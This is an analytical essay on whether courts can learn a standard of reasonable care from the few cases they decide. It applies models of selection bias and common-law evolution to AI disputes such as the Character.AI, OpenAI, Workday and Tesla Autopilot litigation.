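The selection of claims for trial can bias a sample in the opposite direction from the earlier selection of incidents that become claims. In Utah and Colorado, reviewers found negligent injuries in about 1% of the hospital records they sampled. In the insurers' files, reviewers found errors in 63% of the claims with an injury, but in only 44% of those that went to trial. The two groups of reviewers used different definitions, but this can hardly explain such a large gap between hospital care and claims. Estimating the violation rate from trials would greatly overstate how common careless treatment is, and would also understate how many claims are justified.

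Published opinions are an even narrower sample. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, a comparison of published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, warns that appeals are a tiny and systematically unrepresentative share of disputes. It raises the same concern about the opinions trial courts choose to publish.

Court decisions may include especially few of the clearest breaches. Of the 889 malpractice claims that involved an error, insurers paid 614 without a trial, and only 91 reached a verdict. Juries rejected more than half of those 91. Studdert and Mello infer that patients harmed by an error fare poorly before juries, though insurers may also have settled the most obvious errors and left juries the doubtful ones. In either case, training a model on the verdicts would give it many examples of doctors whom juries cleared and few of plainly careless treatment.

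Researchers can correct for this only if they know about the disputes that didn't reach a verdict. They could adjust the malpractice win rate from 24% to 31% because doctors had read the files of the settled claims, and in most fields of law nobody has done that.

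## Models of what courts can learn from the cases they receive

Judges learn about conduct mainly from the disputes that reach them, and the rules they make from those disputes apply to everyone else. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this process to find out whether the law improves as decisions accumulate. The answer depends on who has a reason to go to court and which conduct never leads to a case.

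### Why people might challenge bad rules more often

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued that the law could become more efficient even if judges made no effort to improve it. An efficient accident rule, for example, puts the duty to take care on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. As Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) summarise the argument in *The Evolution of Common Law*, people are more likely to go to court over an inefficient rule than an efficient one, so judges get more chances to replace the inefficient rules.

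*AI and the law* (2024) illustrates this with two people, Quincy and Genevieve. The law makes Quincy responsible for preventing accidents, although Genevieve could do it for less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that prevention would cost Quincy $100,000 over the coming years and Genevieve $40,000. A trial costs each of them $10,000, and a court has an even chance of moving the duty to the other person.

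| | Duty on Quincy (inefficient) | Duty on Genevieve (efficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's expected gain from a trial | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Most the other side would pay to avoid it | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

Quincy challenges the inefficient rule because Genevieve can't afford to pay him not to. When the rule is efficient, Quincy can easily pay Genevieve not to challenge it.

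Rubin (1982) later noted in *Common Law and Statute Law* that the argument depends on what each side has at stake. In the example, both people care about future accidents. If only one does, as with Galanter's repeat players, precedents will tend to favour that side whether or not they are efficient.

Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser later showed formally that the law tends to improve if judges replace inefficient rules more often than efficient ones. Suppose that people challenge 10% of inefficient rules and 4% of efficient ones each year, and that judges choose the new rule by coin toss. Each year 5% of inefficient rules become efficient and 2% of efficient ones become inefficient, so the share of efficient rules settles at about 71%. It never reaches 100% because people sometimes challenge efficient rules too.

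Biased judges can cancel this benefit. If the judges in the example choose the efficient rule only 20% of the time, the share of efficient rules settles at 38%. They need to choose it at least 29% of the time for most rules to end up efficient.

Gennaioli and Shleifer studied a different way biased judges can improve the law. In their model, a dog bites a stranger, and a court must decide whether the owner should have used a leash. The answer depends on how aggressive the dog was and how crowded the place was, each on a scale from 0 to 1. All combinations are equally likely, and a leash is worth using if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The first case raises only the question of aggressiveness, so the first judge sets a threshold for that alone. A later judge must respect this precedent but can distinguish it by adding a rule about crowds. Doing so takes effort, so judges do it only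 if they gain enough from the change.

If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the best first rule sets the threshold at 0.5. It still decides 25% of cases wrongly because it doesn't take crowds into account. An unbiased second judge can reduce this to 12.5%. A second judge who minds a mistake against an owner four times as much as a mistake against a victim reduces it to 17%, with 16 mistakes in owners' favour for every one against them. The biased judge skews the law towards owners but still makes it more accurate than the first rule, by taking crowds into account.

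Gennaioli and Shleifer call their main result the Cardozo Theorem, after an American judge who believed that the eccentricities of judges balance out. If judges can change the law with little enough effort, the changes improve it on average, however biased the judges are. But the law becomes fully efficient only if no judge is biased, changing it takes little effort, and too much care causes exactly as much loss as too little. The judges in this model may be biased, but they know when a precaution, such as leashing a dog, should have been taken, so they don't have to work out what reasonable care requires from a skewed set of cases.

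In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tested whether judges converge on a rule by studying 465 decisions by state appeal courts in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The decisions concerned the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing in tort over purely financial losses. The law did not settle over those years, and it developed differently in different states. The study covers only one rule, and a rule can converge without being efficient. Still, the result counts against the idea that a few hundred decisions on a narrow question will reliably settle it.

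### Conduct that existing rules keep out of court

Gillian Hadfield objected in 1992 that people do not necessarily challenge inefficient precedents more often than efficient ones. Rubin's overview of the field summarises her broader argument that existing rules affect which cases arise, so judges see only a biased sample of possible cases and cannot move the law towards efficiency even if they want to.

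Suppose courts require doctors to order a scan for every patient with a headache, and nearly all doctors comply. Judges then see almost no patients who went without a scan, and the few they do see are suing because something went wrong. If most scans are a waste of money, judges have little chance of finding out. This bias in the cases judges see arises before anyone is injured, so it would remain even if every dispute went to trial.

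Rubin and Priest could reply that a costly rule gives doctors a reason to break it and defend themselves in court. Whether doctors will do so depends on the risk. *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) models courts that do not know the ideal rule and must learn it from cases, while people adjust their conduct to each ruling. In the model, people lose the incentive to do anything legally controversial as the law develops, so cases stop arising and the law settles while parts of it are still uncertain.

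In an invented example, courts have excused conduct up to one point on a scale and condemned it beyond a later point, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap between them. Each step into the gap saves a company $1,000. If a court condemns the conduct, the company pays $10,000 and loses the savings. Suppose that everything the company does in the gap reaches a court. When the gap is 40 steps wide, the company does best by going 15 steps into it, where it has a 37.5% chance of losing and expects to gain about $5,600. The court's ruling narrows the gap. Once the gap is ten steps wide or less, the company no longer expects to gain by entering it, so courts never learn where in those ten steps the threshold lies. If only one act in a thousand reached a court, the company would enter almost any gap, but courts would see very few of its acts.

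Courts can write broader opinions that settle questions beyond the case at hand. According to Parameswaran, a broad opinion reduces uncertainty now, while a narrow one leaves those questions to later judges who may know more. But the uncertainty left by a narrow opinion can deter people from useful conduct, so the cases that would have informed those judges may never arise.

Cameron and Kornhauser are more optimistic in *Learning the Law Together*. In their model, the judge learns something about the best rule from each case, and the law eventually converges on it. It converges faster if people adjust to rulings, because more of the remaining cases then bring new information. The two models seem to differ mainly in whether people keep acting where the law is unclear. If they do, courts learn a lot from the resulting disputes, but courts stop learning if people stay away.

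Even when informative disputes arise, the parties may settle them. Hartline, Linna and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law*, treat a legal system as a learning algorithm and ask whether it learns efficiently. They found that when the cost of going to court is out of proportion to the benefit, people bring too few cases and inaccurate outcomes persist in the disputes that settle. For example, a ruling that corrects a $200 error in each of 1,000 later disputes would be worth $200,000, but the first person to seek it might have to spend $10,000 to recover $200. In the model, the errors disappear over time if somebody can compel people to bring their cases or give them enough incentive. This suggests that a public fund for test cases could be worth far more than the sums in dispute.

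### How ten cases could locate a threshold

A shortage of cases would matter less if courts could learn a great deal from each one, and under simple conditions they can. Suppose that a court can rank conduct from 0 (most careful) to 100 (most careless), that its verdicts are always right and that the decision threshold could lie anywhere on the scale. It first hears a case at 50. If the defendant wins, the threshold must be higher, so the most useful second case is at 75. If the plaintiff then wins, the most useful third case is at 62.5. Each such case halves the range in which the threshold could lie. After ten cases, the range is 100/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 points.

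Random cases are much less informative, because most of them fall where the answer is already clear. After *n* cases spread evenly at random over the scale, the gap averages 2/(*n* + 2) of the scale's length. A court would need about 2,000 random cases to narrow the gap as much as ten well-placed ones would.

The cases do not have to fall exactly in the middle of the gap. Suppose people settle whenever precedent gives a clear answer, so each new case falls at a random point in the remaining gap. Each ruling then leaves two thirds of the gap on average, and about 17 cases are enough.

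| Number of cases | Gap if each case is in the middle of the last gap | Gap if each case is at random in the last gap | Gap if cases are at random on the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 13% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 9% |

This is a serious answer to the view that courts decide too few cases to define a standard. Selection is also an advantage here, because a court that heard a fair sample of disputes would learn about the threshold far more slowly. The trials in Priest and Klein's model, which cluster around a threshold that both sides already know, fall somewhere in between. Ten such cases spread over the tenth of the scale nearest the threshold would let an outsider narrow its location to a little under 2% of the scale.

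### Where the calculation breaks down

Conduct rarely varies along a single scale. Whether a driver took reasonable care depends on the speed, the fog, the traffic and much else. If each feature simply adds a fixed amount for or against the driver, the number of well-placed cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so ten features might take about a hundred cases. But features often interact. Driving at 50 may be safe in fog alone or in traffic alone, but dangerous in both together. If every combination of ten yes-or-no features has its own threshold, courts need 10,240 well-placed cases to find all 1,024 thresholds. With twenty such features, they need more than ten million cases.

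Learning theorists measure how flexible a kind of rule is by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that rules of that kind can sort in every possible way. A more flexible kind of rule generally takes more examples to learn. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* that the dimension is *d* + 1 for rules that add up *d* features. With ten yes-or-no features, the dimension is therefore 11, but it rises to 1,024 if the features can interact in any way. How much courts can learn from a few cases thus depends on how simple the standard is, and nobody can establish that from those cases alone.

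The features may also be a poor guide to how a court would see the conduct. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, give the example of police searches, which the US Constitution forbids if they are unreasonable. Judges can roughly rank searches by their facts in advance, but learn how intrusive a particular search was only by hearing the case. If intrusiveness rose in a straight line with the facts, one or two precedents would settle every future case. Callander and Clark instead let it follow a random path, so that similar searches usually, but not always, deserve similar results. Lower courts draw a straight line between the nearest precedents on either side. If those precedents are at *l* and *r*, the variance of the true result at a point *p* between them is

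σ² × (*p* − *l*)(*r* − *p*)/(*r* − *l*),

where σ² measures how irregular the path is.

Suppose that σ² is 1, that two precedents lie ten steps apart and that each upheld a search by a margin of two units. A search halfway between them has a 10% chance of being unlawful. If the precedents were five steps apart, the chance would be 4%. Outside the range of the precedents, uncertainty grows with distance. A search ten steps beyond the last precedent has a 26% chance of being unlawful, even if the path has no overall trend. New kinds of conduct by AI agents often fall outside the range of existing cases.

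In this model, Callander and Clark found that a higher court should usually compromise between the closest call and the most novel case, choosing one whose result seems likely but whose details would help lower courts decide many others. Either extreme is almost never the best choice. Little may be at stake in the closest call, because a mistake about a barely lawful search does little harm. In a very novel case, the court may be unsure how intrusive the search was but quite sure that it was too intrusive.

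Mistaken verdicts also make the search less reliable. If a court is wrong in one case in ten, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten cases right, and a single mistake sends the search into the wrong part of the scale. Hearing five similar cases at each step and following the majority would raise that chance to 92%, but would take 50 cases instead of ten. Courts are also most likely to err in close cases. If the error rate near the threshold is 40%, the court needs about 130 cases at each step to be 99% sure of the answer.

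Repeated rulings reduce error only if judges reach them independently, but judges are supposed to follow precedent. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews models in which later judges follow earlier ones and so never reveal what they would have decided on their own. Suppose that each court would be right 70% of the time on its own, and that courts rule in successive pairs until both courts in a pair agree, after which all later courts follow that pair. The courts then settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many rule. A majority of 21 independent courts would be wrong only 3% of the time. The legal scholar Eric Talley argues that such cascades require very restrictive conditions, partly because judges explain themselves in written opinions. A later judge who sees that an opinion rests on a weak argument has a reason not to follow it. Jury verdicts lack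 this protection because juries don't give reasons.

The threshold may also move. Going to sea without a radio became less reasonable as radios became cheap and reliable. If the threshold can shift by one point in either direction each year, and a court hears one perfectly placed case a year, the gap never shrinks below two points on the 100-point scale, because old cases become outdated as fast as new ones add information. The standard for AI agents could move faster than this, because a precaution that was impractical for one model may be easy for its successor.

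### Litigants who choose the cases

Learning from cases also requires someone to choose them well, and the people best able to do so may want to mislead the courts. Dutz and colleagues modelled a litigator who brings cases to a high court to influence the lower courts. The high court decides each case by its own fixed rule, which the lower courts do not know and try to infer from its decisions. The litigator knows both the rule and the lower courts' method of inference.

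In the simplest version, lower courts copy the nearest precedent. Suppose the high court would condemn all conduct above 50 and has so far excused a defendant at 10 and condemned one at 90. The lower courts then switch from excusing to condemning at 50, halfway between the two, which happens to be correct. A litigator who wants more lenient law brings a case at 40. The high court excuses the defendant, and the lower courts now switch at 65, halfway between 40 and 90. They will wrongly excuse conduct between 50 and 65, even though the high court decided every case correctly. An opponent could undo this by bringing a case at 60, which the high court would condemn, but only if the opponent had such a case and could afford to litigate it.

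Dutz and colleagues also found that a litigator can gain by bringing a case that is certain to lose, and that choosing the best case available at each step can cause permanent damage that planning ahead would have avoided. When lower courts weigh several features, two cases are enough to produce any rule the litigator can achieve, however many features there are. This holds only if the litigator's preferred weights don't differ too much from the high court's and no precedent already covers the conduct on which they disagree. If an earlier high court left precedents in the way, the litigator may need up to 2*d* + 1 cases, where *d* is the number of features (21 cases for ten features), so new areas of law are the easiest to steer.

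No real litigator knows this much or can find a case with exactly the right facts. Dutz and colleagues warn that we may learn nothing about actual American courts from such a simple model. A high court can also explain in its opinion that it would condemn conduct above 50, which would defeat the strategy in the example. A litigator has much more scope if the court only announces who won.

Other litigants prefer to keep the law unclear. *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025) presents a model in which clearer law usually benefits defendants. Plaintiffs who expect more disputes therefore settle or drop claims, even if going to court would cost them nothing. A regulator can be such a plaintiff. Defendants who expect more disputes may instead create a test case to force a ruling. AI companies might sometimes want to do this to find out what they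 may safely let their agents do.

### Rules made from vivid cases

Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argued that having a real dispute to decide may lead a court to make worse rules, although judges and lawyers often say it helps. A judge who makes a rule has to imagine all the future cases it will cover, and the case in the courtroom can distort that picture. People tend to overestimate how typical a vivid or recent example is. After a hurricane, for example, they overestimate the chance of another. They also stay too close to the first example they consider, even when told to ignore it. Having to decide who wins may narrow a judge's attention further.

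Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court made it very hard for public officials to win libel suits. The plaintiff was an official in Alabama, and the justices saw his suit as a threat to the civil rights movement. Schauer argued that they would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had simply been considering libel against public figures. He noted that no other country had adopted their rule in the following forty years, but he did not claim that it was wrong.

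Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, describes a whole field of law shaped by unrepresentative cases. American courts have developed the law on police searches almost entirely in criminal trials, where a defendant wants to exclude incriminating evidence. Judges are reluctant to let a criminal go free because the police made a mistake, so they have narrowed everyone's privacy rights. They hear much less often from innocent people whom the police searched without finding anything.

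Shahshahani's model limits Schauer's claim. The judge in the model wants both the right result in the present case and the right rule for later ones. If the rule can take account of every relevant fact, these aims never conflict and the case does no damage. Distortion occurs only when the legal test cannot take account of something that matters, such as a death threat against one of the parties. It is more likely when the case is important or close to the threshold, but a close case does less damage if it distorts the rule, because the judge has to move the threshold only slightly to reach the desired result.

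Judges can also limit the influence of a case they know is unusual by writing a narrow opinion, although this leaves more of the law unsettled. Later judges can distinguish the case. Legislators don't have to decide a particular dispute, but they also often act after a vivid disaster, so it is unclear that they would do better. Schauer's psychological evidence comes mostly from experiments on other kinds of decision, so it makes the distortion plausible but doesn't show how large it is in appeal courts.

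A litigator with extreme aims can bring a legal threshold closer to the ideal than chance would, if the litigator has only modest power to choose cases. In another of Shahshahani's models, each case sets the threshold at its own position on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ideal is 0.5. A random case misses the ideal by 0.25 on average. A litigator who wants the threshold at 0.9, and may turn down one case before a random one decides the matter, rejects cases below 0.49. The average miss then falls slightly, to 0.248, because this removes some of the worst cases at the other extreme. If the litigator can wait indefinitely, the threshold ends up close to 0.9 and misses the ideal by about 0.4, which is worse than the average for a random case.

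### Why cases near the threshold cannot reveal the violation rate

Even if courts overcame all these problems and placed the threshold at exactly 70, they would not know how often people crossed it, because that also depends on how people behave. Suppose 1% of the acts of one company's AI agents fall above 70, and 30% of another's do. Both companies could have the same ten disputes, all between 69 and 71, and receive the same ten verdicts. Another thousand rulings in that range would locate the threshold more precisely but leave the violation rate just as uncertain.

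Counting disputes does not solve this, because the second company might face fewer lawsuits than the first if its agents' mistakes were harder to spot. Knowing the threshold would still help someone who could examine the companies' ordinary acts, most of which never lead to a dispute. That person could identify most of the breaches without asking a court and so estimate how common they were.

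## The record of disputes over AI conduct

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each received only one answer a week, OpenAI's models would give about 62 billion answers a year. This is a very low estimate, because many people ask several questions a day, and it leaves out other companies' models. The table divides this estimate by the number of merits rulings courts might make on those answers each year.

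| Merits rulings a year | Answers per ruling |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 billion |
| 100 | 620 million |
| 1,681 (as many as all federal civil trials in the year to September 2025) | 37 million |

Most answers carry much less risk than a hospital stay, so it may be fairer to compare a hospital stay with a year of one person's use. On the earlier estimates for New York, juries judge about one hospital stay in 150,000. To judge the same share of OpenAI's users each year, courts would need to hold about 8,000 trials, nearly five times as many as the federal courts hold in all civil cases. But many of the users live outside the United States, so other countries' courts would share the work.

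A similar calculation for driving in California would also give an enormous number of acts per ruling, but drivers can still learn something about reasonable care from ten decisions. The more serious problem for AI is that courts have hardly begun to say what reasonable care requires.

Two early decisions concerned false information from chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the journalist had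 not believed the answer and Walters had no evidence of negligence. Neither decision offers much guidance on a chatbot that talks to a suicidal teenager or an agent that deletes a customer's files.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A Florida lawsuit might have led to rulings on some of the harder questions. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had used Character.AI, the company's app for talking to invented characters. Garcia also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent, Alphabet. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and the sale of a defective product.

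The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets, Conway dismissed Alphabet as a defendant in May 2025, along with a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress, but let the other claims continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

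The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Courthouse News (2025) reported that Conway had said language models are not speech, but in her order she wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output was speech. The law professor Eric Goldman stressed her qualifier "at this stage" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE thought her analysis cursory. It notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so an appeals court would not normally consider the question until later.

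The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle in principle. Conway dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement took longer than that to complete. Moen found that at least one other family had joined a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California court approved in July. On 15 October, Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice, so she cannot bring the same claims again. The docket does not give the terms. Three other families settled with the company and dismissed their suits that month.

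No court therefore decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. The courts also did not decide what precautions a company must take for teenage users, whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, or whether Google shared responsibility as an investor and supplier of services. Another plaintiff could raise these questions, but probably not against Character Technologies soon, because the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy, since Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also reports that the company struggled to earn revenue.

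### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such claims against OpenAI under one judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years.

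The rulings so far are procedural or temporary. In a case about a murder and suicide, for example, a federal judge let the plaintiff's claims run alongside a similar case in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The judge decided which courts could hear the dispute, not whether OpenAI had designed ChatGPT carefully.

The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A court could rule on the first accusation by comparing OpenAI's advertising with what the company knew about the risks, so the ruling might do little to establish how ChatGPT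 should have responded in any particular conversation. Iowa's suit could be more informative about AI agents, because it includes a separate count over how OpenAI tested them.

Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that, at the start of December, the families suing in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. No court in these cases has ruled that the companies took reasonable care, so the lack of liability rulings is not evidence that they did.

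The number of lawsuits is also poor evidence of how often chatbots cause harm. The eight states that sued in October used the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so their suits are weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be. One organisation, Tech Justice Law, had worked on about sixteen of the private suits by then. A doubling in the number of suits may only mean that more families have heard about the litigation and found a lawyer.

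Suppose one answer in a million breaches a legal standard. On the low estimate of 62 billion answers a year, that would be 62,000 breaches, and 50 lawsuits would cover fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If the breach rate were ten times lower, there would still be 6,200 breaches, easily enough to produce the same 50 suits. Even if every allegation were true, we could not tell from the suits which rate was right.

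### One ruling for a billion decisions

If a company uses the same AI model for millions of decisions, a court might be able to settle them all with one ruling on the model. The best test of this idea so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software.

Workday sells software that companies use to manage job applications. One of its AI features compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He claims that the AI features discriminate by race, age and disability. The surviving age claim relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages older applicants, even unintentionally.

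In 2025 Mobley asked the court to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Rita Lin quoted the figure in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), but called it a rough estimate that did not account for the limits on who could join. The figure counts applications rather than people, and it includes applications from people under 40 and from people whom no AI feature had assessed, so it does not estimate how many decisions Workday's AI made.

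Lin did not think the size of the group was a reason to refuse. The question of whether the AI system had a disparate impact on older applicants would have the same answer for everyone in the group, so their claims would "rise and fall together". This is close to the argument that one ruling could settle millions of decisions. But Lin was deciding only whether to send the notice, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the test for that as a "low bar". Workday could still show later that its system did not work the same way for everyone.

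Job applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring software, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb. More than 15,000 joined. *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in June Judge Lin also let claims under California law continue.

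On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three AI features in dispute and trained them on different data. It adds that each customer decides whether to switch a feature on and how to configure it, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It says only 112 of the roughly 600 employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on any of the three features.

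An invented example shows why the settings matter. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants apply to each of three employers. The software rates 400 of the younger applicants "strong" and another 300 "good", and it rates 300 of the older applicants "strong" and 350 "good".

| Whom the employer interviews | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Older rate as a share of younger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
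| Only applicants rated "strong" | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Applicants rated "strong" or "good" | 700 | 650 | 93% |
| Applicants referred by staff, whatever their rating | 200 | 200 | 100% |

US agencies have long treated a figure below 80% as a rough warning sign of discrimination in hiring. Only the first employer falls below it, even though all three received the same ratings. One ruling could establish that the software rates older applicants lower, but a court would still need to know how each employer used the ratings.

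Lin partly anticipated this in the 2025 order. A uniform practice can have a disparate impact overall even if some employers' results show none, and the court could decide liability for the whole group before considering individual damages. Workday would not be liable where an employer had chosen all the screening criteria and the software only applied them, as a spreadsheet would.

Workday's argument counts against settling every rejection with one ruling, but it does not mean that courts would have to judge each rejection separately. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, and many of their decisions depend on three features. Without the software, each organisation might have its own screening practice for a court to examine. If courts ruled first on each feature and then on the most common ways of using it, a few dozen rulings might cover a very large number of decisions. A mistaken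 ruling would affect as many decisions as a correct one, and a ruling on an old version of a feature might not apply to its replacement.

The case also suits this approach unusually well because disparate impact is about a pattern across many people, whereas negligence is usually about what somebody did on one occasion. Many of the relevant circumstances of a chatbot conversation come from the user, and no two conversations are quite alike. Conway's distinction in *Garcia* helps show the difference in scope. A ruling on one reply to one teenager would have been much narrower than a ruling that Character.AI needed an age check, which could have applied to all its users.

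Nobody has yet shown in court that one ruling can settle millions of AI decisions. In Mobley's case against Workday, Judge Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion for class actions and Workday's motion to break up the group on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. Workday denies the claims. It pointed out in *Trust by Design* in January 2026 that the court had made no substantive findings against it, which was still true that November.

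### Where courts have made decisions

Courts have been quicker to decide cases about driver assistance. In 2023, juries in two California trials found for Tesla after crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. But in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash in *Benavides v. Tesla* and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. The driver had been using Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend.

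Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The next month it settled a suit over a California crash that killed a 15-year-old boy, shortly before trial. Tesla may have wanted to avoid a second bad verdict, but the public learned nothing from that case about how Autopilot should have behaved.

These disputes reached juries partly because the harm in a fatal crash is obvious and the police investigate it. The car may also store a record of what happened. In *Benavides*, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered important data from the car after Tesla said it could not find them. The jury found the design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate, but its findings set no precedent for other manufacturers.

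Copyright disputes have produced more legal reasoning. In June 2025, two federal judges in California decided that AI companies' use of books to train their models was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. One of the judges added that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeal court ruled that fair use did not cover ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it remains unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

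Copyright owners have several advantages over someone whom an AI system has harmed in a conversation. Many are publishers, which sue often and can afford a long case. The developer's copying is often undisputed, so a judge can decide the legal question without a trial. US law also lets owners of registered works claim at least $750 for each work infringed without proving financial loss, so a claim over hundreds of thousands of books can be very large. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

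Copyright rulings about AI concern how developers obtained and used their training data. They do not help anyone decide whether a model took reasonable care when it gave medical advice or moved a user's money. Counting them as rulings on AI conduct would greatly overstate how much courts have decided about it.

### Why people harmed by AI may never sue

Many people will not know that an AI system affected them. A job applicant's rejection email might reflect a model's rating, a recruiter's opinion or both. Workday argued in a 2025 brief that applicants had no way to determine whether its software had denied them a recommendation. Workday was arguing against notifying them, but the same difficulty is a reason to expect few complaints. Later that year the court ordered Workday to name the employers that had used one of its AI tools, according to People Matters' *Workday ordered to name customers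 who used AI hiring tech*. Most applicants could not have identified those employers themselves.

People who know that AI was involved may still not know who is responsible. Workday maintains that employers make the hiring decisions, while an employer might blame the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can no longer defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of such a tool. The rule helps applicants in that state, but only if they suspect discrimination.

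Users may also have agreed not to go to court. The terms of many online services require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the dispute, usually in confidence. An arbitrator can rule on the merits, but the ruling sets no precedent, and other users rarely see it. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. A federal judge refused xAI's request to send a dispute over automatic subscription renewals to arbitration because the notice of the terms on the company's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough, according to Bot Mutiny. A company can fix that problem by redesigning the page. Arbitration clauses generally do not bind people who never accepted the terms, such as the owner of a website that an agent damages. Court cases may therefore involve such people more often than AI disputes as a whole do.

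A claimant also needs a record of what the AI system did. KQED reported that the father of a 15-year-old who died had enough of his son's ChatGPT conversations to know that two related words appeared 32 times in three sessions. Other families have much less. A lawsuit against Google about a 13-year-old who used its Gemini chatbot relies on her school's logs of her searches. According to Bot Mutiny, those logs include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. Courts can order a company to produce records. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge gave OpenAI about a week or less to hand over one user's chat logs in a stalking case. But the plaintiff has to sue first, often without knowing what the records contain.

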